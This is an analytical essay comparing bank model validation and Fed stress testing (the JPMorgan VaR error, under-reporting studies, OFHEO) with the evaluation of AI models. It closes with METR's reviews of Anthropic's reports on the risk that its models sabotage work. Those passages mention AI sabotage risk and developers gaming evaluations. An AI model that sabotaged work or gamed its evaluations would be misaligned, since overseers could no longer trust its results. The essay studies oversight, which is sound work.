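Britain and Canada have taken a different approach. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles include independent validation, and it calls for each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks and counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. Canada's regulator evidently thought that general principles could apply to AI despite how fast it is changing.

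### What an AI company would need

Most parts of the bank system have a plausible counterpart in an AI company, but each would be weaker there.

| In a bank | In an AI company | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models and their important variations | Register of every version tested, including internal and abandoned ones | An outsider with a routine right to inspect it |
| Statement of purpose | List of the uses that the developer has tested | A settled intended use |
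| Review of conceptual soundness | Review of training data, training signals and test design | A theory that predicts behaviour from the design |
| Challenger model | An older model, a rival's model or a second team's tests | Assurance that the two do not share the same faults |
| Back-testing | Comparison of the model report with failures after release | An agreed measure of loss, and records of many harms |
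| Validators who can restrict use | Testers who can delay or limit a release | Protection from executives who want to launch |
| Internal audit | Check of which tests staff ran and which results reached the board | Established standards for the auditors to apply |
| Bank examiners | No close equivalent in the United States | A supervisor with examination powers |

The lack of examiners weakens the practices in every other row. A bank's inventory is useful partly because an examiner can ask why a model has no validation report, or why a restriction disappeared. The inventory also shows anyone who can read it whether a test took place. Even a perfect register of an AI company's tests would leave customers no better informed if only the company's executives saw it.

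Losses are easier to measure in banking than in AI. In the example, a default cost $12,000, so the validator could work out what a wrong prediction would cost and how large a trial the bank could afford. There is no agreed figure for the harm from a chatbot that flatters a distressed user, or from a small chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. Without such a figure, a developer and a validator can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether it should stop a launch.

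Without a settled use, it is harder even to say what counts as out of distribution. A bank that applies a credit model for salaried borrowers to delivery drivers is plainly using it outside its purpose. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developer advertises that range.

One way around this is to validate uses instead of models. The OCC's November framework lets banks classify AI by the consequences of failure and the freedom they give it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents. SR 11-7 also divides the work between developer and customer. Vendors should supply test results and state their product's limitations, including where its use may be problematic, and banks should validate their own use of the product against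 their own outcomes. Hospitals that tested Epic's model on their own patients were doing the customer's part of that work.

### The case for and against copying the banks

The best argument for copying the banks is that their methods do not require anyone to understand a model completely. Banks often buy models whose code they cannot see. For these, SR 11-7 tells them to rely more on benchmarking and on changing the inputs to see what happens. Outsiders can do both with a language model. Much of the rest of the guidance covers who runs the tests, who can object, and what they must write down. An AI company could adopt all of that without waiting for a breakthrough in interpreting neural networks. For example, a register of tested versions would have recorded all 27 private models that Meta tried on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

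The most serious objection is that a bank's validator protects the bank's own money. The regulators justify objective validation by saying that model risk "is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". If the loans to delivery drivers go bad, the bank loses money, so its shareholders should want to hear the bad news. When an AI model fails, users or strangers may bear most of the harm. The validator's warning could then lose her employer a profitable launch and save it very little. Separate reporting lines and sensible bonuses would not remove that conflict, though liability or a supervisor able to impose costs might reduce it.

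An annual review is also too slow for a developer that releases several models a year, and back-testing reveals little about a disaster that has never happened. Severe recessions are rare too, which is why the Federal Reserve wanted challengers there, but banks at least have past recessions to learn from.

Applying a faithful copy of SR 11-7 to AI would not make bad results public. The guidance provides for reports to managers, boards, auditors and supervisors, but does not require banks to publish validation reports. Reporting AI results to similar groups would still be better than keeping them within the development team, especially when the findings would be dangerous to publish, but customers choosing between two models would need more than this.

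The written record and the power to restrict a release are most worth copying first, because neither requires measuring losses or settling a model's purpose. Staff validators' independence deserves less confidence. JPMorgan had examiners, measurable losses and a model with a defined purpose, yet it still approved a flawed risk model in January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 came out.

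## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and how banks report their own risk

The model that JPMorgan approved in January 2012 estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. Banks commonly calculate VaR by applying the price changes from each of the past 250 trading days to their current holdings and ranking the resulting losses. If the 13th-largest loss is $100 million, the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is about $100 million, because only 12 of the 250 days, or about 5%, would have produced a larger loss.

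VaR does not measure how bad those other days could be. On one day in late 2024, JPMorgan's trading loss was 2.6 times its VaR, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*. This method also assumes that prices will move roughly as they did in the past year. Banks still use VaR to limit the risks their traders take, and regulators use it to decide how much capital a bank needs. Traders and banks therefore both have reasons to prefer a low figure.

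### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London staff also traded credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against borrowers defaulting, and lost more than $6.2 billion on them in 2012. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

Most of what is known comes from two 2013 reports, one by a task force of JPMorgan's managers and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A committee of the bank's board reviewed the task force's work and agreed with its substance, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US securities regulator, told Fortune (2013) that hiring outside law firms did not make the bank's review less biased while its own employees were directing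 it. But the task force criticised the bank harshly over the new risk model, and the Senate's investigators gave a similar account.

In mid-January 2012, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. They expected a new model to lower the VaR by the end of the month. Of the three conditions for effective challenge (incentives, competence and influence), influence was the first to fail, because a limit has little force if managers raise it when traders exceed it. According to the trade magazine CFO, some of the CIO's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The CIO's chief risk officer was also new and still learning the job.

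The CIO believed the old model overstated its risk, so it developed the new one itself. The task force found that the man who built it had never built a VaR model before and had not received the help he asked for. JPMorgan had a Model Review Group, independent of the CIO, to catch mistakes like his. The group noticed that staff had to run the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. According to *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post that quotes the task force, the group approved the model anyway but said the CIO should automate it and fix another significant flaw.

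The reviewers found these problems but did not make the CIO fix them before using the model. The task force thought pressure from the CIO for a quick decision might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers also relied on the CIO's own limited back-testing, so the people who wanted the model approved controlled the evidence for it. According to the Senate report, the new model cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million.

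After the losses, the Model Review Group looked at the model again and found that the CIO had never automated it. The group found several other errors, including one in how a spreadsheet measured changes in rates. The modeller had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. This halved every measured change, because the sum is twice the average. For example, if a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105).

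A validator could have caught this error by entering two rates and checking the answer on a calculator, so missing it was a failure of competence, or at least of care. The error may not explain the whole drop in VaR, because the new model also used a different method and contained other mistakes.

The bank also had something close to a challenger model. In late February, a separate measure that JPMorgan used to calculate capital showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. According to the Senate report, a senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the results as "garbage", partly because they were two to three times higher than before. The eventual loss was close to $6.3 billion partly by coincidence, since the measure estimated losses in a very bad year, not the losses expected in the next one. Still, such a large jump needed an explanation. The manager worked for the office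 whose risk was being measured, so he had an incentive to dismiss the figure, and nobody more independent forced an investigation.

The OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank and had the power to question it, received reports showing the breached limits and the sudden fall in VaR. The Senate investigators found that the OCC did not ask about them at the time, and that JPMorgan had left some of the CIO's results out of its regular reports to the OCC.

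### How the higher figure came out

In early April, journalists reported on the London trader's huge positions, after other traders had noticed them. JPMorgan's first-quarter results, published later that month, gave the CIO's VaR as $67 million. On 10 May, the bank disclosed the model change and initial losses of about $2 billion. It had gone back to the old model, which put the first-quarter VaR at $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

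If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and $129 million was the correct figure, the CIO could expect to lose more than $67 million on about 12 trading days in a quarter. An investor who saw only the lower figure, reported as a 95% VaR, would have expected such losses on three.

JPMorgan later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had not been required to disclose the change before May. Its finance chief argued that the "interim change" did not legally count as a model change because the bank had reversed it by the time it filed its quarterly report, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by Better Markets. By that reasoning, a bank could change models, publish a favourable figure and change back without having to disclose it.

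JPMorgan's shareholders bore the loss, so they had good reason to want an accurate model, but the traders and their managers had more to gain from a low risk figure until the losses arrived. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, although the bank made a record profit that year. It also asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and gave its risk committee a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer. These changes should give the people who check models more influence.

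### Why a bank might report too little risk

Banks are commonly tempted to report too little risk, though few have lost $6 billion on one portfolio. The international Basel rules let many large banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Under the traditional market-risk rules, a bank multiplies its value at risk (VaR), measured at 99% confidence, by at least three. Regulators then count exceptions, the days when losses exceeded the VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. Up to four carry no penalty, but the multiplier rises with the fifth exception and reaches four at the tenth.

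Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, its losses follow a normal distribution and it has a clean record. The table shows what the bank gains by reporting a lower VaR.

| Reported VaR | Capital required at first | Expected exceptions in a year | Capital required after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $300 million | 2.5 | $300 million |
| $80 million | $240 million | 8 | $300 million |
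| $50 million | $150 million | 31 | $200 million |

A bank that reports $80 million saves $60 million of capital at first, and after a year the penalty only raises its requirement to what an honest bank would need. A bank that reports half its true risk needs less capital than an honest bank even after the maximum penalty. Regulators can also respond to so many exceptions by making the bank fix its model or withdrawing permission to use it. But even a temporary saving could be attractive to a bank that is short of capital.

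### Comparing predictions with losses

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for this pattern in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. Outsiders cannot see a bank's true VaR, so the researchers counted exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceeded its reported VaR. They found that when a bank's equity capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) fell, the bank had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. Under-reporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures. It was also more frequent at banks with larger trading operations.

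A sudden market shock can cause exceptions even at a bank that reports its risk honestly. In the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the largest US banks had more exceptions than in any quarter since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. A stronger sign of under-reporting is that exceptions increase most at the banks with the most to gain from it.

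Another possible explanation is that a bank with a poor risk model loses money, which reduces its capital, and then has more exceptions because the model is still poor. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. A poor model alone would not be expected to get worse just where that benefit increases, so this supports their conclusion that banks under-report to save capital.

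Loan models can be checked by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to the new model-based rules in stages. Under those rules, a lower estimate of a borrower's chance of default reduced the capital the bank needed for the loan. The estimates used to set capital were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

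Most companies are unlikely to default in any one year, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted default rate can be large. If a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default and 2% do, twice as many have defaulted as it predicted. Under the Basel formula for a typical corporate loan, a bank needs about $92 million of capital for every $1 billion lent if the default probability is 2%, but only about $74 million, roughly a fifth less, if it is 1%.

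Germany introduced these rules in 2007, just before the financial crisis, but the crisis does not seem to explain why banks' estimates were too low. If the recession had pushed defaults above even careful predictions, it should also have done so for loans still under the traditional rules, where a low estimate did not save any capital. An earlier paper on German loans, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in banks' estimates for those loans.

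Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based rules, even though the models rated those loans as safer. This is even harder to explain as honest error, because it suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged borrowers for it while giving regulators a lower estimate. In a later version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) reported that under-reporting was greater at banks that gained more from it.

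Both methods assume that banks record their losses honestly. JPMorgan's traders had also valued some of their positions too favourably, and the bank later had to reduce its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Hiding losses this way can make a bad model look accurate, because fewer days count as exceptions.

### Comparing banks that made the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower under one agreement. The banks are all estimating the same borrower's chance of default, so their estimates should be similar, and they can be compared without waiting for defaults. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

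Some banks may be more optimistic than others or have different data, so the researchers also compared each bank with itself at different times. Suppose Bank A and two other banks lend to the same company, and Bank A loses much of its capital between the first year and the second.

| Estimated chance of default | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the other two banks | 2.3% | 2.9% |
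| Bank A's difference from the average | −0.3 points | −1.1 points |

The gap of 0.3 points in the first year could easily be an honest disagreement. By the second year, the other banks have raised their estimates of the company's risk while Bank A has lowered its own, just when a low estimate is most useful to it. One case proves little, but the same pattern across many loans is hard to explain by a bank's usual way of modelling.

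Plosser and Santos found that this pattern held after they controlled for lasting differences between banks, and that it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. A low estimate saves more capital on a large loan, and is harder for outsiders to dispute when the borrower is opaque.

They also checked whether the low estimates might reflect better information. If banks short of capital knew something reassuring about their borrowers, the estimates from those banks should have helped explain the interest rates on the loans, but they explained the rates less well than other banks' estimates did.

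This method can miss under-reporting that all the banks share. If every lender in the example had halved its estimate, the table would still show that Bank A had moved away from the others, but not that all the figures were too low. Comparing the estimates with actual defaults would reveal the shared error, but only once enough borrowers had defaulted.

### Does this mean that validation failed?

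Many differences between banks' models may well be honest. Banks have different customers and records of past defaults, and experts disagree about how cautious an estimate should be. A bank that is short of capital might also have cut its modelling staff, which would make its estimates less informative without anyone intending to mislead. But staff cuts don't so easily explain why the errors tend to be in the bank's favour. The studies are therefore better evidence of a general bias than of deceit at any particular bank.

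The three studies are weaker evidence about validation. They compare banks, or loans, that differed in how much the bank gained from a low estimate, and none compares banks that had independent validators with similar banks that didn't. German banks underestimated defaults by up to one percentage point, but without any checks they might have underestimated them by two. In that case, validation would have removed half the error and the studies would still have found a bias.

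None of these studies isolates the effect of SR 11-7 either. German banks were subject to their own supervisors' rules, and comparing American banks before and after SR 11-7 would be difficult because regulators changed much else after the financial crisis. The guidance that replaced it in 2026 may allow a better test. Researchers could compare how models' errors change at banks just above and just below its $30 billion threshold, although smaller banks seldom use their own models to set capital.

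JPMorgan's case can't settle the matter either, because a successful review would have left much less evidence. If the Model Review Group had rejected the CIO's model, there would probably have been no Senate investigation or public report. The case does show that a bank can still use a model after its independent reviewers find real problems with it.

### Several evaluators, one AI model

Plosser and Santos's method is the easier one to apply to AI. Many uses of AI have no clear outcome to count, and nobody wants to wait for a disaster to learn whether a developer underestimated the risk. Comparing evaluators only requires several of them to test the same version of a model. Epoch AI did a simple form of this when it reran GPQA Diamond.

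Following Plosser and Santos, researchers could also check whether the gap grows with the incentive. Suppose a paid evaluator and a government institute test the same models. The evaluator may always score them a little lower because it uses simpler prompts. It would be more worrying if the evaluator's results became more favourable, relative to the institute's, for a developer that had begun to provide most of its income. Researchers could run a similar check on whether developers' own results look unusually good when a bad result would delay a launch.

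This would take many tests. Suppose each evaluator gives a model 200 tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool, and the model completes about half of them. The difference between the two scores would then have a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance, too large to detect a bias of 3 points. Averaging the difference over 25 models would reduce the standard error to 1 point, small enough to detect the same bias. Using identical tasks would reduce the noise further, but differences in prompts, tools and time allowed would add to it. The evaluators would need to record those details and publish every result, or the comparison would suffer from selective reporting too.

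AI evaluators can often settle a disagreement by running the test again. Banks lack this advantage, since two banks that disagree about a borrower can't rerun the year to see how often it defaults. If one AI evaluator finds that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks and another gets 44%, the first can try the second's prompts and tools. If the model did not cheat and had not seen the answers, the higher score shows that it has the skill, and the lower one probably reflects weaker elicitation.

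Agreement between evaluators is less informative, because they may all have had too little time or used the same weak set-up supplied by the developer. Their scores would then be similar but too low. If a developer gives only one evaluator access before release, there is no second result to compare.

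## The Federal Reserve's stress tests: the supervisor runs the test and publishes the result

Bank supervisors can assess risk themselves instead of relying on banks' own estimates. Every year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, calculates how much each large US bank would lose in it, and publishes each bank's results. Banks supply the data, but they do not choose the test and cannot withhold a bad result.

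### One bank, step by step

The test starts with a scenario, a set of figures that describes the imaginary recession and is the same for every bank. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The 2026 test covered 32 banks.

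Staff then run each bank's data through the Federal Reserve's own models. A policy statement in the Federal Register (2019) explains that the Federal Reserve avoids using banks' models as far as possible, because studies had found that they often projected materially different losses for the same portfolios. Among reasonable assumptions, the Federal Reserve chooses the one that produces larger losses or lower revenue. It also assumes that banks keep lending throughout the recession, so a bank can't improve its result by promising to shrink. A separate unit inside the Federal Reserve validates the models, much as a bank's validators check the bank's own.

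Suppose a bank has $11 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Its capital ratio is 11%. The models produce these losses:

| Loans | Amount | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $40 billion | 2% | $0.8 billion |
| Commercial property | $30 billion | 9% | $2.7 billion |
| Business loans | $30 billion | 7% | $2.1 billion |
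| Credit cards | $10 billion | 18% | $1.8 billion |
| All | $110 billion | 6.7% | $7.4 billion |

Over the nine quarters of the test, the bank would earn $4.4 billion before these losses. Ignoring tax, its capital would therefore fall by $3 billion, and its ratio from 11% to 8%. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends, say half a percentage point, to this three-point fall. The total, 3.5%, is the bank's stress capital buffer. Particle.news' *Fed Sets Final Bank-by-Bank Capital Requirements Effective Oct. 1* explains that a bank's requirement is this buffer plus a minimum of 4.5%. This bank therefore needs 8%. The biggest banks' requirements also include a surcharge. A bank faces limits on dividends and bonuses if its actual ratio drops below its requirement.

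If the bank could use its own model, it might estimate commercial property losses at 5% instead of 9%. The buffer would then drop to its legal floor of 2.5%, and the bank would need $1 billion less capital. Studies of banks' internal models have found errors in that direction, especially at banks that were short of capital.

### Naming weak banks in 2009

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced the first of these tests, which covered the 19 largest banking organisations. Investors were reluctant to put money into any of them because they could not tell which were close to failing. In May, supervisors announced that ten of the 19 needed about $75 billion more capital between them.

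Observers widely regarded the exercise as credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks, according to *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015). *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined share prices around the announcement and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value. So the published figures were useful even though investors already suspected the bad news.

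Naming a weak bank can cause it to fail when it would otherwise have survived, because its depositors and lenders may withdraw their money. In 2009, any bank that could not raise the missing capital from private investors could get it from the Treasury. Frame and colleagues consider this critical to the test's credibility. A bad result meant that a bank would get more capital, so lenders had less reason to withdraw. The Treasury's backing probably also made supervisors more willing to report large shortfalls.

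Without such support, publishing everything can do harm. Goldstein and Leitner, in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, find that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times. Suppose, for example, that 100 banks each need $100 million to survive and can raise it only by selling an asset. Half the assets are worth $120 million and half $90 million, but nobody can tell which are which. Buyers pay the average, $105 million, and every bank survives. If the regulator publishes the values, the 50 weaker banks get only $90 million each and fail.

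In bad times, the weaker assets might be worth only $70 million. The average would then be $95 million, and all 100 banks would fail if the regulator disclosed nothing. If it disclosed every result, 50 would survive. But if it named only 17 of the weak banks, the other 83 would have assets worth slightly over $100 million on average, and all of them would survive.

This argument against publishing bad results is much weaker for AI. Publishing a bad result doesn't make an AI model work any worse, and customers who stop using it are usually responding to a real fault. Security flaws are an exception, but an evaluator can delay publishing the details without hiding the fact that the model failed.

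### A published test that went out of date

The United States had tied capital requirements to a stress test once before, with disastrous results. By mid-2008, the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and required it to calculate whether they could survive ten years of severe conditions.

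OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, which took effect in 2002. Prominent economists concluded that if the companies met its standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. The government took control of them in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards had changed a great deal. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted.

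The researchers then re-estimated the model every quarter with newer loans. Its forecasts improved much more, and expected defaults began to rise substantially in 2005. When they also added variables such as credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income, the test showed a shortage of capital a year before the rescue. In the second quarter of 2008, OFHEO's original version still showed that the legal minimum capital was enough.

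The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO had house prices falling by 11% from peak to trough, but they actually fell by 18%. Worse, the scenario had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. With the actual path of house prices and the improved model, the test would have shown a shortage by the end of 2006. That finding depends on hindsight, since no regulator in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, but the earlier warning from updating the model did not require a correct forecast of the crash.

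Even an up-to-date model would have missed part of the danger, because the test covered only loans the companies already had. Mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. In the 1990s, policymakers had considered including future loans but decided that the difficulty of predicting them outweighed the benefit.

Publication may have contributed to the failure. The law required OFHEO to disclose the whole test, so the agency printed the scenarios, equations and estimates in the government's official journal. Frame and colleagues suggest that this made any material change administratively cumbersome. A test can become outdated this way even if nobody tries to exploit it. But the companies could also see that the formula did not use credit scores, so they knew that buying loans made to borrowers with poor credit would not in itself raise their capital requirement.

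However, the researchers could diagnose the failure so precisely because OFHEO had published its equations. The companies did not release data on individual loans at the time, so the researchers used a commercial dataset instead. Publishing a test's formula is of limited use if outsiders cannot compare its predictions with what happened.

### Should the banks know the test in advance?

For years, the Federal Reserve published its scenarios and results but kept much of its models secret. The usual reason was that if banks knew the models, they could choose assets to suit the test and take risks where it measured risk badly. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, gave this reason in a 2016 speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

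The bank in the worked example could do this easily. Commercial property loans lose 9% in the scenario and business loans lose 7%. If the bank restructured $10 billion of its property lending as business loans to property companies, its projected losses would fall by $200 million, even if the borrowers were just as likely to default.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that secrecy also has a drawback, because banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing a test they cannot predict. Suppose a new kind of loan would earn a bank $10 million if the Federal Reserve's model rates it as safe. If the model rates it as risky, the bank will have to sell the loans and lose $30 million. A bank that sees a 30% chance of a risky rating expects to lose $2 million on average, so it does not lend. If it could see the model, it would lend whenever the model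 rated the loans as safe, including some cases in which the model was wrong.

The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing fell to 20%, the bank would expect to gain $2 million and would make the loans. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve underinvestment, but that some disclosure may still be better, for example when capital shortages do not do much harm. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much harm results when a bank exploits a mistake in the model. For the largest banks in a financial crisis, that harm can be enormous.

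Secret AI safety tests could have a similar side effect. If a developer does not know which chemistry questions an evaluator considers dangerous, it may train its model to refuse ordinary ones too. The evaluator could reduce this by publishing the categories and some examples while keeping the test questions private.

Banks also object that they cannot see the models, so a bank whose capital requirement is too high because a model is wrong has no way to prove it. In 2016, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, argued that the Federal Reserve was breaking the law on how agencies make rules. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* replied that the transparency the committee wanted would make the tests much less effective and another crisis more likely. In December 2024, banking groups sued the Federal Reserve. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that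 opaque models had led to volatile results.

The 2019 policy did limit one kind of unfairness, because the Federal Reserve would not tell any bank anything about the test that it did not also tell the public. Chatbot Arena has no such rule about what it tells developers.

### What the Federal Reserve changed

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its method for designing scenarios and the scenarios for the 2026 test. It also proposed to make this consultation permanent. Under the proposed timetable (summarised in KPMG, 2025), it would publish full documentation of the models by 15 May each year and the next year's scenarios by 15 October, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

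Early publication gives banks time to adjust their assets. The proposal would limit this by testing the assets that banks held on 30 September instead of 31 December (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal*, 2026). If the scenarios came out in October, a bank could no longer change the assets being tested. It could still avoid assets on which the published models project large losses, because it would know most of the models from the previous year.

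Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr opposed the whole package of proposals in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He warned that the test could become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". He expected banks to game the test and models to become less conservative, both of which would lower capital requirements.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented, arguing that the freeze kept buffers at outdated levels and that this was the stagnation he had predicted. In the results it published that June, the Federal Reserve projected that the banks would have over $708 billion of losses and that their combined capital ratio would fall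 by only 1.6 percentage points. Because of the freeze, these results did not change any bank's buffer.

The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one in late September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve will ask for comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028, it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two results.

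The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level. Two-year averaging would by itself halve the typical annual change in the buffer if each year's result varied independently of the last. But averaging also delays the effect of a bad result. A bank whose result rose from 3% to 5% would have a buffer of only 4% in the first year.

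Under the new rules, banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will use the one that causes the larger loss. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a developer can test several versions of a model and keep the best.

It is too early to know whether Barr is right. OFHEO's worst mistake was never re-estimating its model, whereas the Federal Reserve's 2019 policy provided for new data every year. If routine updates remain exempt from consultation, the test should not become as outdated as OFHEO's did. New kinds of risk are more worrying, because adding them may require a material change and therefore a round of comments from the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, reportedly wants a more radical change, in which supervisors would stop setting capital requirements with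 the test and use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

### Keeping AI tests private

Evaluators of AI models keep some test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. To examine the effects of this practice, Dave and colleagues simulated six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of users over 40 months. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

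Each simulated developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted combination of these abilities, and users' satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matched most closely. They compared a simulation in which all the benchmarks were public with one in which all were private.

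When language models made the decisions, private tests narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. With fixed rules, private tests narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks.

The three got worse because a private test may not measure quite the same thing as the public one. In a simplified clinical benchmark that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, a model with 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 60.5. If the private questions are half knowledge and half reasoning, the same model scores 65, because reasoning, its stronger area, counts for more. If satisfaction among doctors who use the model stays at 58, the gap between the score and their satisfaction grows from 2.5 points to 7.

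When Dave and colleagues made the tests in the simulation private without changing what they measured, this pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, almost all of the effect of secrecy came from the changed scoring, and on most benchmarks the developers' models were no better or worse than before.

The simulation generates hypotheses and is not field evidence. The researchers chose by hand what each benchmark measures, and they did not check whether any real private test has shifted in this way. The results also depend on the users, since four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening when the researchers counted only users who care most about safety. With a different starting set of benchmarks, clinical and legal reasoning never got worse in the runs with fixed rules.

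Still, the hypothesis is easy to check. An evaluator with a private medical test could ask independent doctors to read the questions and judge whether they match the public description. It could also compare the models' scores with their later performance in hospitals. Without such checks, outsiders could not tell that a test of medical knowledge had become a test of general reasoning.

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish every developer's results by name, along with the scoring rules. It can release old questions once it stops using them, so that researchers can look for mistakes, as Frame and colleagues did with OFHEO's equations. Their analysis came seven years after the failure, and checks on AI tests should ideally come sooner.

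It is harder to keep a test secret for AI than for banks. The Federal Reserve runs its stress-test models on its own computers, and a bank sees only the result. An evaluator that tests an AI model through the developer's servers sends the developer every question. Unless the evaluator can run the model elsewhere or stop the developer from keeping the questions, it will need new questions for each round, much as the Federal Reserve writes a new hypothetical recession every year.

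## METR inside Anthropic: access, redaction and adverse findings in 2026

An evaluator working inside an AI company can read the company's test results and question the staff who produced them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR this kind of access. METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's safety reports under terms that varied a good deal, and some of what it published contradicted the company.

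METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR says it is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier ones, but it does accept a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models.

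### A year of reviews

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared its drafts with and without redactions. METR then asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. It also admitted that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

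METR (2026) separately reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one from 3 March, and recommended that readers start with its review of the earlier version.

In May, METR (2026) did the same for the automated research part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

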